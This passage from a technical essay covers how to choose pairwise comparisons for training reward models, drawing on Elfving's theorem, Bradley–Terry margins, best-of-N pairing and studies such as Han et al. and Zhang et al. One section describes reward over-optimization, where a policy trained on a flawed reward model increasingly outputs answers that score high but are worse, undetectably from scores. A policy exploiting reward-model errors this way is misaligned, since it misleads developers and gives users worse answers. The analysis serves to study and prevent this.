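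Sagnol (2014), in *Lecture #5 Notes*, states the general theorem geometrically. Each possible measurement has a vector, which in our case is the difference vector of a pair. We plot these vectors and their negatives and take the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them. A ray from the origin in the direction of the target contrast $c$ leaves this shape at a point $tc$, which is a weighted average of some of the plotted vectors. Each vector's weight is the best share of measurements to give its pair, and the resulting variance is proportional to $1/t^2$.

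This version assumes every measurement is equally noisy. A Bradley–Terry vote provides information $p(1-p)\,vv^\top$, so we multiply each difference vector $v$ by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *A Geometric Characterization of c-Optimal Designs for Heteroscedastic Regression* (Dette and Holland-Letz, 2009) explains that the theorem then gives a locally optimal design.

The same result has a simple algebraic form. We write the target contrast as a weighted sum of difference vectors, $t=a_1v_1+\dots+a_mv_m$. There are usually many ways to do this, and the best design uses the one that makes

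$$\sum_k\frac{|a_k|}{\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}}$$

as small as possible. Each pair's share of the votes is proportional to its term in the sum, and the variance of the estimated contrast is the square of the sum divided by $n$. In the council example, the terms are $2/\sqrt{0.197}$ for A against B and $1/\sqrt{0.235}$ for E against F, which gives the earlier split of 686 and 314 votes.

Sagnol shows that finding the best weighted sum is a linear program, a standard optimization problem that computers solve quickly. The solution never needs more pairs than there are features. With 20 features, for example, 20 well-chosen pairs are enough to estimate one contrast as precisely as possible, although each pair may need many votes.

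### Three demonstrations and one new output

Suppose answers to a question differ only in how much detail they give, which we measure by $x$. The reward is $ax+bx^2$, so each answer has the feature vector $(x,x^2)$. The demonstrations are at −1, 0 and 1, and the one at 1 is the best. A new output is at 2. The target contrast is

$$(2a+4b)-(a+b)=a+3b,$$

and its vector is $(1,3)$.

The demonstrations form three pairs, with difference vectors $(1,1)$ for the answer at 1 minus the one at 0, $(-1,1)$ for the answer at −1 minus the one at 0, and $(2,0)$ for the answer at 1 minus the one at −1. We assume the rewards are close enough for every vote to be nearly even. As Nyarko notes, the information matrix then takes the same form as in a linear model with constant noise, and each vote measures a reward difference with a variance of about 4.

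Elfving's theorem gives the best design. The top edge of the convex hull runs from $(-1,1)$ to $(1,1)$, and the ray toward $(1,3)$ crosses it at $(\tfrac13,1)$. That point is two thirds of $(1,1)$ plus one third of $(-1,1)$, so two thirds of the votes should go to the pair {0, 1} and one third to {−1, 0}. Since $t=\tfrac13$, the variance is 9 × 4/n, or 36/n.

| Pairs compared | Assumed reward | Variance of the target contrast |
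|---|---|---|
| two thirds {0, 1}, one third {−1, 0} | quadratic | 36/n |
| half {0, 1}, half {−1, 0} | quadratic | 40/n |
| all three pairs equally | quadratic | 56/n |
| only {−1, 1} | quadratic | not identifiable |
| only {−1, 1} | linear | 1/n |
| new output against the best demonstration | either | 4/n |

The D-optimal design divides votes equally among all three pairs and needs 56% more votes than the best design. Votes on {−1, 1} are the least useful because they only help estimate $a$, while the target depends mostly on $b$. Leaving that pair out matters more than finding the exact best split between the other two, since an even split is only slightly worse.

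More demonstrations between −1 and 1 would not help. For any two outputs in that range, the second entry of the difference vector is between −1 and 1, so the top edge of the hull stays where it is and the best variance is still 36/n.

The two designs that use only {−1, 1} show how much a design's usefulness depends on the assumed form of the reward. If the reward is linear, comparing the best demonstration with the worst estimates the new output's lead four times as precisely as comparing the new output with the best demonstration directly, because the two demonstrations are twice as far apart. If the reward is quadratic, the same votes don't determine the lead, because $(1,3)$ is not a multiple of $(2,0)$.

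### The same ranking with opposite answers

Two possible rewards show what the votes have to distinguish. In both, $a$ is 0.20.

| | $b=-0.06$ | $b=-0.08$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at −1 | −0.26 | −0.28 |
| Reward at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward at 1 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Reward at 2 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| New output minus the best demonstration | 0.02 | −0.04 |

The demonstrations have the same ranking in both cases, but the new output is better than the best demonstration in the first case and worse in the second. So we couldn't tell whether to prefer the new output even from a correct ranking of all the demonstrations. The cone condition fails because $(1,3)$ is $2\,(1,1)-(1,-1)$, and the minus sign means one of the judges' preferences counts against the new output.

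The difference between the two cases appears only in the vote shares. The answer at 1 beats the answer at 0 with 53.5% of the votes in the first case and 53.0% in the second. The answer at 0 beats the answer at −1 with 56.5% in the first case and 57.0% in the second. The answer at 1 beats the answer at −1 with 59.9% in both, so no number of votes on that pair would distinguish the two cases.

A lead of 0.02 means winning only 50.5% of votes. Detecting so small a lead takes a great many votes, and few developers would need to do it. Making both weights ten times as large, so that $a=2$ and $b=-0.6$, gives a more realistic case. The new output then leads the best demonstration by 0.2 and should win 55% of votes against it.

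But the demonstrations are now further apart too, so votes between them are more predictable. The best variance rises from 36/n to about 80/n. The share of votes on {−1, 0} rises from 33% to 44%, because that pair is now the more lopsided of the two and needs extra votes. Keeping the original split would give a variance of about 84/n, so a poor guess about the rewards matters little here. Directly comparing the new output with the best demonstration still gives a variance of about 4/n, so its advantage over the best indirect design has grown from a factor of 9 to a factor of 20.

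### When there are many possible new outputs

A reward model usually has to find the best of many new outputs, not just check one. Fiez and colleagues distinguish the measurable set $\mathcal X$, which contains what the experimenter can measure, from the target set $\mathcal Z$, which contains the items to choose from. Here, $\mathcal X$ contains the difference vectors of the pairs that people can compare, and $\mathcal Z$ contains the feature vectors of the outputs we want to rank.

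The outputs people compare and the outputs the reward model must judge can overlap fully, partly or not at all. In drug discovery, for example, a laboratory may test doses that would be unsafe for patients because the results help predict which safe dose works best. Similarly, people could compare answers that no developer would release, if those comparisons showed which releasable answer is best.

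Fiez and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of measurements. Let $z_*$ be the best item in the target set and $\delta$ the probability of error we are willing to accept. A design gives each measurement $x$ a share $\lambda_x$, and $M_\lambda=\sum_x\lambda_x\,xx^\top$ is its information matrix per measurement. If the noise is normal with variance 1, any method that picks the right item with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the true weights, needs on average at least

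$$\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\;\cdot\;\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{z\neq z_*}\;\frac{(z_*-z)^\top M_\lambda^{-1}(z_*-z)}{\big(w\cdot(z_*-z)\big)^2}$$

measurements. The numerator is the variance of the estimated difference between the best item and a rival, and the denominator is the square of the true difference. The maximum picks out the rival that is hardest to rule out, and the minimum chooses the design that makes this easiest.

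To apply the bound to the new output and the best demonstration, we treat nearly even votes as measurements with variance 4. With a lead of 0.02 and an error probability of 5%, we need at least about 190,000 votes if people compare only demonstrations, and about 21,000 if they compare the new output directly. With the larger weights and a lead of 0.2, the same calculation gives roughly 4,300 and 210 votes, respectively.

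With only one rival, minimizing the ratio is the same as finding the best design for a single contrast. Fiez and colleagues express the answer in terms of how far one can stretch the target vector before it leaves the convex hull of the measurement vectors and their negatives, as in Elfving's theorem.

The bound also explains why reducing uncertainty about every feature equally is wasteful. In a standard test problem for these methods, there are $d$ items, each with a different single feature, and only the first item's feature has value. Another item is almost identical to the first but has a little of the second feature, which makes it very slightly worse. The only hard question is whether the first item is better than this near copy. The two differ almost entirely in the second feature, so the most informative item to measure is the second one, even though it is worthless in itself. A design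 that divides its measurements equally among all $d$ features needs about $d$ times as many to answer the question.

As before, the best design depends on the unknown weights, because they determine which item is best and which others are close to it. Fiez and colleagues prove that for some problems, any design fixed in advance without knowing the weights needs on the order of $d$ times as many measurements as one made for the true weights. They avoid most of these extra measurements by measuring in rounds and dropping items that are clearly worse than another.

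A fixed design can still work well if the possible new outputs differ from the demonstrations in similar ways. In the example with three demonstrations, the best share of votes for the pair {0, 1} is 70% if the new output is at 1.5, 67% if it is at 2 and 62.5% if it is at 3, with the rest going to {−1, 0}. We therefore need to know that the new output will differ in detail, but not exactly how detailed it will be.

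### Choosing pairs to improve a policy

Han and colleagues start by considering the policy that will result from the comparisons. They propose generating many answers to each prompt and then choosing which pairs to show people, because generating extra answers costs little compared with having people judge them. They choose all the pairs before collecting any votes, which suits companies that send comparisons to annotators in large batches.

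They measure the quality of a policy $\pi$ by its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$, the model before preference training. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The policy with the highest quality by this measure is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

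It writes good answers more often than the reference does, but still depends on how often the reference writes them.

Han and colleagues then train a policy with DPO on $n$ comparisons and ask how far its quality falls short of the best. Their answer depends on the design through a single number,

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{-1}\big).$$

With linear features, $\Sigma$ is proportional to the average of $vv^\top$ over the compared pairs. It resembles the information matrix but omits the factor $p(1-p)$, which affects only the constants in their bounds because they assume bounded rewards. $I$ is the covariance matrix of the features of the best policy's answers, averaged over prompts.

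Up to constants, this trace is the average variance of the estimated reward difference between two answers to the same prompt, both drawn from the best policy. It therefore gives the most weight to directions in which the best policy's answers often differ, and none to directions in which they never differ. Replacing $I$ with $cc^\top$ for a single contrast $c$ recovers the c-criterion.

They prove that, with enough comparisons, the shortfall of the DPO policy is with high probability at most a constant times the trace divided by $n$. They also prove that no method of training a policy from the same comparisons can have an average shortfall below $\beta/2$ times the average trace divided by $n$, where both averages are over a prior distribution of possible rewards. The two bounds match except for constants, so a design with a small trace is close to the best possible in this setting.

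The bounds assume that votes follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the family of policies includes the best policy exactly. They also assume that the pool for each prompt contains answers that differ in every direction that matters and that the design puts some votes on each of those directions, so the theorem assumes that the span condition holds.

The trace also depends on the best policy, which nobody knows in advance. Han and colleagues replace it with the reference policy and prove that the resulting design approaches the best design as the distance between the two policies shrinks to zero.

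They tested this in simulations and on language models:

- In a simulation with 12 features, 200 prompts and 16 candidate answers per prompt, their design had the smallest shortfall for every number of comparisons they tried. It was 4% to 44% below that of Dope, which chooses comparisons to learn a ranking, and 58% to 61% below that of a version of ActiveDPO that chooses all its pairs in one batch.
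- They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Choosing 175 comparisons from 1,000 prompts gave a better balance between reward and distance from the reference than taking the first 175. Choosing one pair from eight answers to each of 175 prompts also beat comparing the first two answers.
- They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on half or 60% of the 160,800 comparisons in the training part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. Models trained on the chosen comparisons won more often than those trained on the first comparisons in the dataset, at all three levels of randomness tested.

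The simulations also included a simple rule that compares the answers the reference policy writes most often. It did badly, and in one simulation it hardly improved with more votes. This is a warning about the many preference datasets that consist of whatever a model happens to write.

The language-model results are weaker evidence for the criterion than the simulations are. Both experiments compared the criterion only with an arbitrary selection, so another sensible rule might have done just as well. The models were also small by current standards, which Han and colleagues list as a limitation.

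### The best policy near the reference

The trace criterion chooses comparisons for improving a policy near its reference, and these can differ from the comparisons we need to judge an output far beyond it. Suppose the reference policy writes the three demonstrations at −1, 0 and 1 equally often and almost never writes the new output at 2. If we calculate $I$ from the reference policy and minimize the trace, the best design compares all three pairs equally. That design is right for ranking the three demonstrations, but its estimate of the new output's lead has a variance of 56/n, when 36/n is possible.

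The smaller $\beta$ is, the more the best policy differs from the reference. Suppose the reference writes an excellent answer once in a million attempts, and that answer's reward is 3 higher than the usual answers' reward. With $\beta=1$, the best policy writes it about 20 times in a million, so the answer hardly affects the trace. With $\beta=0.1$, its odds against the usual answers rise by a factor of $e^{30}$, about ten trillion, and the best policy writes almost nothing else.

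In the second case, the exact criterion would weight the excellent answer correctly. But the best policy is then far from the reference, so the guarantee for using the reference in its place no longer applies. The version that developers can calculate therefore works best when they are looking for a modest improvement.

To judge outputs beyond those the reference policy writes, an experimenter can keep the formula but build $I$ from the contrasts between the best demonstration and the kinds of output a stronger policy might write, rather than from the features of the reference policy's answers. The trace then adds up the variances of those contrasts. This requires some idea of what better outputs will look like, which has to come from somewhere other than the reference policy.

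### If we don't know the features or the form of the reward

All of these designs assume we know which features matter and how they affect the reward. Broniatowski and Celant call knowing the degree of the polynomial "an important and strong assumption", and assuming we know how features affect the reward of a piece of writing is much stronger.

Suppose the assumption is slightly wrong and the true reward is $ax+bx^2+0.01x^3$. The extra term changes the reward of each demonstration by at most 0.01. If we still treat the reward as quadratic, we estimate the target contrast by adding twice the lead of 1 over 0 to the lead of −1 over 0. This gives $a+3b+0.01$, but the new output's true lead is $a+3b+0.07$. The error is 0.06, three times the lead of 0.02 we were trying to detect. Collecting more votes does not reduce it.

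A fourth demonstration at ½ would barely reveal the extra term, because a quadratic fitted to the other three would predict its reward with an error of less than 0.004. The quadratic's error on the new output is 16 times as large. Held-out demonstrations are therefore a weak test of whether a reward model has the right form beyond the demonstrated range.

Statisticians have looked for designs that tolerate some error in the assumed form. *A Simple Solution for Optimal Chebyshev Regression Extrapolation* (Hoel, 1966) extends the theory from polynomials to other families of functions that cross zero a limited number of times, but the experimenter still has to choose the family. *On Model Robust Design for Polynomial Regression* (Cook and Thibodeau, 1977) defines a measure of how well a design performs when the true function lies outside the assumed model.

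We can also assume a more flexible form. If we allow a cubic term, the three demonstrations no longer determine the new output's lead, and we need a fourth. Even with the best choice of points, going from a quadratic to a cubic raised the variance in the original problem from 49 to 676. A more flexible form makes the prediction less likely to be biased, but we need many more votes to make it precise.

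The best design for fitting a simple model can also hide evidence that the model is wrong. In standard addition, chemists add known amounts of a substance to a sample, measure the response and extend a straight line back to find how much was there originally. *Deriving the Variance-Minimizing Design for Standard Addition via c-Optimality* (Gössler, Hofer and Goessler, 2026) shows that the best design measures at only two concentrations. The exact split depends on unknown quantities, but dividing the measurements equally still beats the usual evenly spaced designs in the cases studied. However, two points always lie on a straight line, so this design can't show whether the response is curved. For the same reason, comparing only the best and worst demonstrations can't show whether the reward is curved.

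With language models, researchers must also choose the features. Han and colleagues used the model's internal representation of each answer, which they reduced in the HH-RLHF experiment to the 128 combinations of features that varied most among the answers. The resulting design beat an arbitrary selection, so a design can help with ordinary answers even if its features are only approximately right. But the reduction discards features that hardly vary in the pool, and one of those features may be what makes an output better than anything in the pool.

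The most reliable solution is to show people the new output. Comparing it with the best demonstration gives an estimate with a variance of 4/n that doesn't depend on having the right features, whether the reward is linear, quadratic or something else. If the new output doesn't exist yet, an output between it and the best demonstration still helps. Adding an output at 1.5 to the three demonstrations reduces the lowest possible variance for the output at 2 from 36/n to about 11/n under the quadratic model, and reduces the error from the unmodeled cubic term from 0.06 to 0.04.

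## How good the compared outputs should be, and how far apart

In the council example, answer A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and D's is 1 higher than C's, so judges should prefer the better answer 73% of the time in both pairs. But A and B are demonstrations, while C and D are better than any demonstration. An experimenter choosing pairs has to decide both how good the two outputs should be and how far apart their rewards should be, which is the pair's margin.

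The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the margin between two outputs, so we can work out the best margin without knowing how good the outputs are. Their quality still matters because strong outputs may differ in features that weak ones lack, and because mistakes about strong outputs do more harm once a policy trains on the scores.

### The best margin for measuring one weight

Suppose we want to know how much readers value evidence. Each extra supported claim adds an unknown amount $\theta$ to the reward, and we can choose how many more supported claims one answer has than the other. If the difference is $s$ claims, the margin is $m=s\theta$, and one vote provides this much information about $\theta$:

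$$s^2\,p(1-p)=\frac{1}{\theta^2}\;m^2\,\sigma(m)\big(1-\sigma(m)\big).$$

As the margin $m$ grows, $m^2$ rises but $p(1-p)$ falls, because the result becomes easier to predict. Setting the derivative of their product to zero gives $m\tanh(m/2)=2$, so the product peaks at a margin of about 2.4, where the better output wins about 92% of the time.

| Margin | Better output wins | Votes needed, relative to the best margin |
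|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 7.5 times |
| 1 | 73% | 2.2 times |
| 2 | 88% | 1.05 times |
| 2.4 | 92% | 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.08 times |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.6 times |
| 8 | 99.97% | 20 times |
| 10 | 99.995% | 97 times |

The true weight on evidence in the council example is 1, so the best whole number of extra claims is two. Nobody knows the weight before voting starts, but a rough guess is enough, since any margin between 1.5 and 3.5 provides at least three quarters of the maximum information. Guessing too narrow is safer than guessing too wide, because half the best margin provides 58% of the maximum and twice the best margin only 42%.

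Keeping the margin narrow also helps when votes are few, because it makes a unanimous result less likely. At a margin of 2.4, the better output has a 42% chance of winning all ten votes, and then no finite estimate of the margin fits best.

The points above apply to measuring the size of a weight. If we only want to know whether evidence helps or hurts, a wider margin is always better, because a single vote at a margin of 5 gives the right answer 99.3% of the time. Wide pairs are therefore useful for learning whether a feature makes an output better or worse, but not for learning how much of one merit readers would trade for another.

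### When everyone can predict the vote

At a margin of 10, the worse output wins about one vote in 22,000, and those rare upsets provide nearly all the information. Such saturated votes are a particular problem when people compare every output with one weak reference, because the votes become more predictable as the outputs improve.

Suppose two strong outputs lead the reference by 5 and 4.5. Estimating the difference between them with a standard error of 0.25 takes about 7,800 votes if people compare each output with the reference equally often, but 68 if they compare the two outputs directly.

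Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, work out the general pattern for two items whose rewards are about $r$ and differ by a small $\epsilon$. Finding the better one through separate yes-or-no answers about each item takes on the order of $e^r/\epsilon^2$ answers, each equivalent to a comparison with a reference whose reward is zero. Also allowing direct comparisons of the two items reduces the main part of that number to the order of $1/\epsilon^2$, although the method still needs some initial answers for a first estimate of the weights.

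They also prove that saturation can make a problem very hard even if the best item has a clear lead. Let $\kappa_0$ be the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ among the available measurements. For a certain family of problems, any method that finds the best item with probability above 15/16 needs, for at least one possible set of weights, an average number of answers of at least

$$c\left(\frac{1}{\kappa_0}\right)^{\frac{1-\epsilon}{1+3\epsilon}},$$

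where $c$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is now a parameter of the family, at most one half. When $\epsilon$ is small, the cost grows almost in proportion to $1/\kappa_0$, which is 22 for a lead of 3, 150 for a lead of 5 and 22,000 for a lead of 10. In these problems, the cost can grow exponentially with the number of features. With ordinary numerical measurements and equally clear leads, it would grow only in proportion to that number.

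This is a worst case, in which the experimenter can't compare two items directly. Real comparisons may be much less saturated. Jun and colleagues fitted a logistic model to people's judgments of which of two shoes was more comfortable, sporty, open or pointy, and found that $\kappa_0$ was around 0.1. At that value, people would split about 89 to 11 on the most predictable pair.

### Evenly matched pairs

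Researchers who design choice surveys often recommend asking people to compare options with nearly equal estimated value, a practice that *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) describes as utility balance. This practice seems to conflict with a 92% win rate. Adaptive conjoint analysis, a popular survey method in which people rate how much better one option is than another, has used questions with balanced options since the late 1970s. *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs* (Huber and Zwerina, 1996) applied the idea to surveys in which people only choose an option, using prior guesses about their preferences to make the options in each question more evenly matched. In one example, the number of balanced pairs rose from none to 11 out of 15, and efficiency improved by 33%.

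The two recommendations apply to different situations. In the evidence example, only one feature changed, so the margin had to grow with the difference in evidence. If another feature can offset that difference, the vote can be even when the difference is large.

Suppose we know that every extra 100 words lowers the reward by 0.5. An answer with two more supported claims and 400 more words than another then has a margin of zero. A vote on this pair gives 1 unit of information about the weight on evidence, compared with 0.42 for the same two claims without the extra words. But if we don't know the weight on length, the vote only shows how evidence trades off against length.

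Too much balance can also be a problem. Hauser and Toubia note that Huber and Zwerina's improved design was rightly not perfectly balanced. When people rate how much better one option is, perfect balance makes the information matrix singular, so some weights are not identifiable. In Hauser and Toubia's simulation, adaptive conjoint analysis was 26.5% less efficient than a fixed design.

Votes on perfectly balanced pairs also can't show that a new output is better than the best demonstration. If every compared pair has a reward difference of zero, so does every weighted sum of their difference vectors, so an output better than the best demonstration can't satisfy the span condition. Near-ties show which combinations of features are equally good, but we need some uneven pairs to learn that one output is better than another.

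Kanninen (2002), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, derives D-optimal designs that strike this balance by using one attribute to set the choice probabilities. Length could play that role for written answers. We can calculate the best margin for pairs if the other attributes vary independently between two levels and the adjustable attribute gives every pair the same margin. With $d$ unknown weights, the determinant of the information matrix is proportional to

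$$m^2\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^d,$$

which is largest when $m\tanh(m/2)=2/d$. The better output should then win 92% of votes when one weight is unknown, 82% with two, 74% with four and 67% with eight. The more weights we want to measure at once, the more evenly matched the pairs should be.

The right margin also depends on the criterion and on how well we can predict the votes. Rose and Bliemer (2005) warn in *Constructing Efficient Choice Experiments* that many researchers generate a single orthogonal design, in which attributes vary independently, without calculating its efficiency. Two such designs can differ in efficiency because they produce different choice probabilities.

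### Why errors at the top do the most damage

A reward model's rare mistakes can become common in a policy's output once the policy trains on its scores. Suppose nearly all of a policy's answers have a reward and a score of 0, but one in 1,000 has a flaw that lowers its reward to −2 and raises its score to 5. With penalty $\beta$, the best policy for these scores again weights each answer's original probability by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. The flawed answers then make up about 1% of the output when $\beta=2$, 13% when $\beta=1$ and 96% when $\beta=0.5$. As $\beta$ decreases, the average score rises while the average reward falls, which is called over-optimization.

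Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, ask which mistakes cause the most harm. For each prompt, they assume that the true rewards of the original policy's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an answer's reward equals its rank. They also assume that the reward model only reshuffles these ranks, so that its scores are spread evenly too. Let $g(u)$ be the true reward of the answer that the reward model scores at $u$. The trained policy's average true reward is then

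$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}.$$

How far the policy moves from the original depends only on $\beta$, so we can compare different mistakes at the same distance. The exponential weight is largest for the answers with the highest scores, and the top tenth of the ranking carries about 15% of the weight when $\beta=1$ and about 63% when $\beta=0.1$.

The table shows the average true reward for three rankings. The original policy's average is 0.5.

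| Reward model's ranking | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.2$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| worse half in reverse order | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| better half in reverse order | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

When the penalty is strong, mistakes in either half do about the same harm. As the penalty weakens, mistakes in the worse half stop mattering. When the better half is ranked in reverse, true quality rises at first and then falls back toward where it started. The average score rises from 0.58 to 0.98 in the same way for all three rankings, so the developer can't detect the problem from the scores.

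Zhang and colleagues conclude that ranking the best outputs correctly is enough. In their calculations, a reward model that ranks only the top 10% of outputs correctly soon approaches the best possible result as training moves the policy away from the original, and one that ranks the top 40% correctly is nearly optimal throughout.

But the weight in the formula depends on an answer's score, not its true quality. If the reward model reverses the order of the best tenth, the average true reward at $\beta=0.1$ falls only from 0.90 to 0.89. If it swaps the best tenth with the worst tenth, the average falls to 0.33. The most harmful error is giving a top score to a bad output, such as an answer made entirely of headings. Comparisons among excellent outputs won't prevent that error if none of them has the flaw, so people also need to compare good outputs with bad ones that the reward model is likely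 to overrate.

The theorem is also limited for our question because it measures reward by rank among the original policy's outputs, so an output far better than all of them counts as barely better than the best of them.

### Refining a rubric with good and great answers

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained policies on rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. A language model checks an answer against each criterion, and the answer's reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric from each prompt. It then read a pair of answers, identified what distinguished them, and added or revised criteria. In a medical example, two answers scored equally until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis.

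The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the diverse pairs, the researchers collected 16 answers per prompt from a range of strong models. When they used several pairs, each round compared the two answers that scored highest on the current rubric.

They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each rubric. The next table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The last two columns show how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of stronger and weaker answers, with ties counted as errors.

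| Rubric refined with | General wins | Health wins | Finance wins | Accuracy on stronger pairs | Accuracy on weaker pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no pairs | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| one good pair | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| one great pair | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| four great pairs | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 68.9 |
| four great, diverse pairs | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 69.8 |

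Refining the rubric with one great pair led to better policies than refining it with one good pair in all three areas. The great pair also made the rubric more accurate on stronger answers, while the good pair helped more on weaker ones. In long training runs on health and finance, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then got worse. When the rubrics were refined with four diverse pairs, the decline came much later.

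Accuracy on strong pairs doesn't fully explain policy quality, though. Training on the diverse pairs produced the best policies but slightly lower reward model accuracy on strong answers than training on the other great pairs. There was also no test with four good pairs, so the gain from quality alone is clear only for a single pair.

These results come from a language model refining a rubric, not from human votes. GPT-4.1 could read two excellent answers and write down why one was better, but a vote records only which one a person chose. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the final policies, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would agree with its judgments.

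The same researchers had less success with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, which didn't become a better guide for training when they added 5,000 answers from outside the policy to 5,000 of the policy's own. They suggest such a model can learn superficial features of the outside source instead of quality. They also note that others have made the approach work with far more data, up to 20 million samples.

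### Pairing the best of several outputs with another

Developers often try to get better training pairs by generating $N$ answers to a prompt and using the best as the preferred answer. The rejected answer is either the worst or a random one of the others. With $N=2$, this is an ordinary comparison.

Pukdee and colleagues ask what reward function a model learns from such pairs. The calculation is simplest if the rejected answer is a fresh random draw, not one of the $N$ candidates. The preferred and rejected answers are then independent, and they proved in an earlier paper on comparison data that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly in this case. An answer's learned reward is the logarithm of the ratio between how often it appears as the preferred answer and how often it appears as the rejected one.

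Let $F$ be the share of the policy's answers that are no better than a given answer, and $F'$ the same share for a worse answer. The learned margin between the two is

$$N\log\frac{F}{F'}+B_N,$$

where $B_N$ stays bounded as $N$ grows. The learned reward ranks answers correctly, but its margins reflect how common answers of different quality are, not how much better people think one is.

With $N=8$, the leading term is 8 × log(0.90/0.50) = 4.7 between answers at the 90th and 50th percentiles, but only 8 × log(0.99/0.95) = 0.33 between answers at the 99th and 95th. If every individual answer is rare, $B_N$ reduces both figures by an eighth, to 4.1 and 0.29.

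In best-of-eight selection, an answer has to beat seven other random answers to become the preferred one. An answer at the 90th percentile does so 48% of the time, and a median answer less than 1% of the time. An answer at the 99th percentile succeeds 93% of the time, and one at the 95th percentile 70% of the time. Best-of-eight selection therefore clearly separates very good answers from average ones, but barely separates the 99th percentile from the 95th. Best-of-$N$ selection would need an $N$ of about 59 to give those two top answers a learned margin of 2.4.

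A larger $N$ widens the learned margins but can reduce connectivity, because the same few top answers appear in most pairs. Connectivity also depends heavily on how the developer picks the rejected answer. The table below shows how often both answers in a pair are strong.

| How the pair is made | Both in the better half | Both in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| two random answers | 25% | 1% |
| best of eight and a random one of the rest | 43% | 3.3% |
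| best and worst of eight | 0.4% | one in 100 million |

Pairing the best answer with the worst gives wide margins but almost no comparisons between strong answers. If the worst comes from a separate batch of eight, the leading term of the margin between the 99th and 95th percentiles rises from 0.33 to 13. But learning that margin from votes would require data in which answers this good are the worst of eight, which almost never happens.

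Pukdee and colleagues combine the two effects in a bound on accuracy. The part due to limited data is proportional to $1/(N^2\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the connectivity, so a larger $N$ helps only if connectivity falls more slowly than $N^2$ rises. Measured connectivity fell as $N$ grew in their experiments, but their theory doesn't prove that it always collapses, because their upper bound on connectivity includes a term that doesn't shrink with $N$.

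On artificial data with 16 items, a large $N$ worked best when there were few pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, $N=2$ did at least as well as larger values, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than $N=8$. On real prompts from UltraFeedback, with answers from Llama 3.1 8B and labels from another reward model, a larger $N$ again helped when pairs were scarce, but $N=2$ never became more accurate than the larger values. Training on 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with $N=2$, though it took twice as many generated answers.

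The paper recommends a large $N$ when human labels are scarce. This advice is less convincing than it looks, because the experiments count training pairs, and finding the best of $N$ answers takes more than one judgment. The paper says this takes $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. A knockout among eight answers has three rounds and seven comparisons, and all seven could serve as training data. The advice makes more sense when a person can pick the best of several options at a glance, as with images.

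### When adding strong outputs lowers accuracy

The margin formula implies that generating answers from a stronger policy can also improve the data. Answers at the 99th and 95th percentiles of one policy may be at the 90th and 50th percentiles of a stronger one, which would raise the learned margin between them from 0.33 to 4.7 with $N$ unchanged. Pukdee and colleagues call the share of answers that fall between two others in quality the "between mass", and recommend generating answers so that this share is large for the pairs that matter most.

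They tested this on safety, mathematics and general instructions by making answers in a chosen quality range more or less common. Each reward model trained on 512 pairs with $N=4$. Adding more high-scoring answers lowered accuracy in all three areas. For safety, accuracy improved most when low-scoring answers became more common. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who got better results from better pairs.

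Pukdee and colleagues test whether a reward model orders a fixed set of pairs correctly, and many of those pairs include a weak answer. In the mathematics test, the correct answers averaged a score of about 25 and the incorrect ones about 15, while the policy's usual answers already scored around 25. Zhang and colleagues instead measure how good a policy becomes after training on the reward, when weak answers have become rare.

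Making strong answers more common can harm accuracy on weak ones, because the reward model then has little data on how to order them. Pukdee and colleagues kept every answer in the top 30% but only a fifth of the others. The preferred answer is the best of four, so both answers in a pair are below the top 30% only if all four candidates are. The expected number of such pairs falls from about 123 of 512 (24%) to about 5 (1%).

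Zhang and colleagues' rubrics didn't have this problem because the strong pairs added criteria to a first rubric that already agreed with the judge on 66% of the weaker pairs. A reward model that starts with no knowledge of the task also needs comparisons at lower levels, including some that compare weak outputs with strong ones.

To recognize and rank outputs that are better than any demonstration, the reward model has to be accurate on strong outputs, so some pairs should consist of two strong outputs. The difference in reward between them may be small, but an experimenter can widen it by editing one of them. For example, D backs four claims with evidence. If we remove the evidence for two of them, the edited copy's reward is 2 lower, and D should win 88% of the votes. Because both versions come from the same source, the reward model can't use a source's style to tell them apart.

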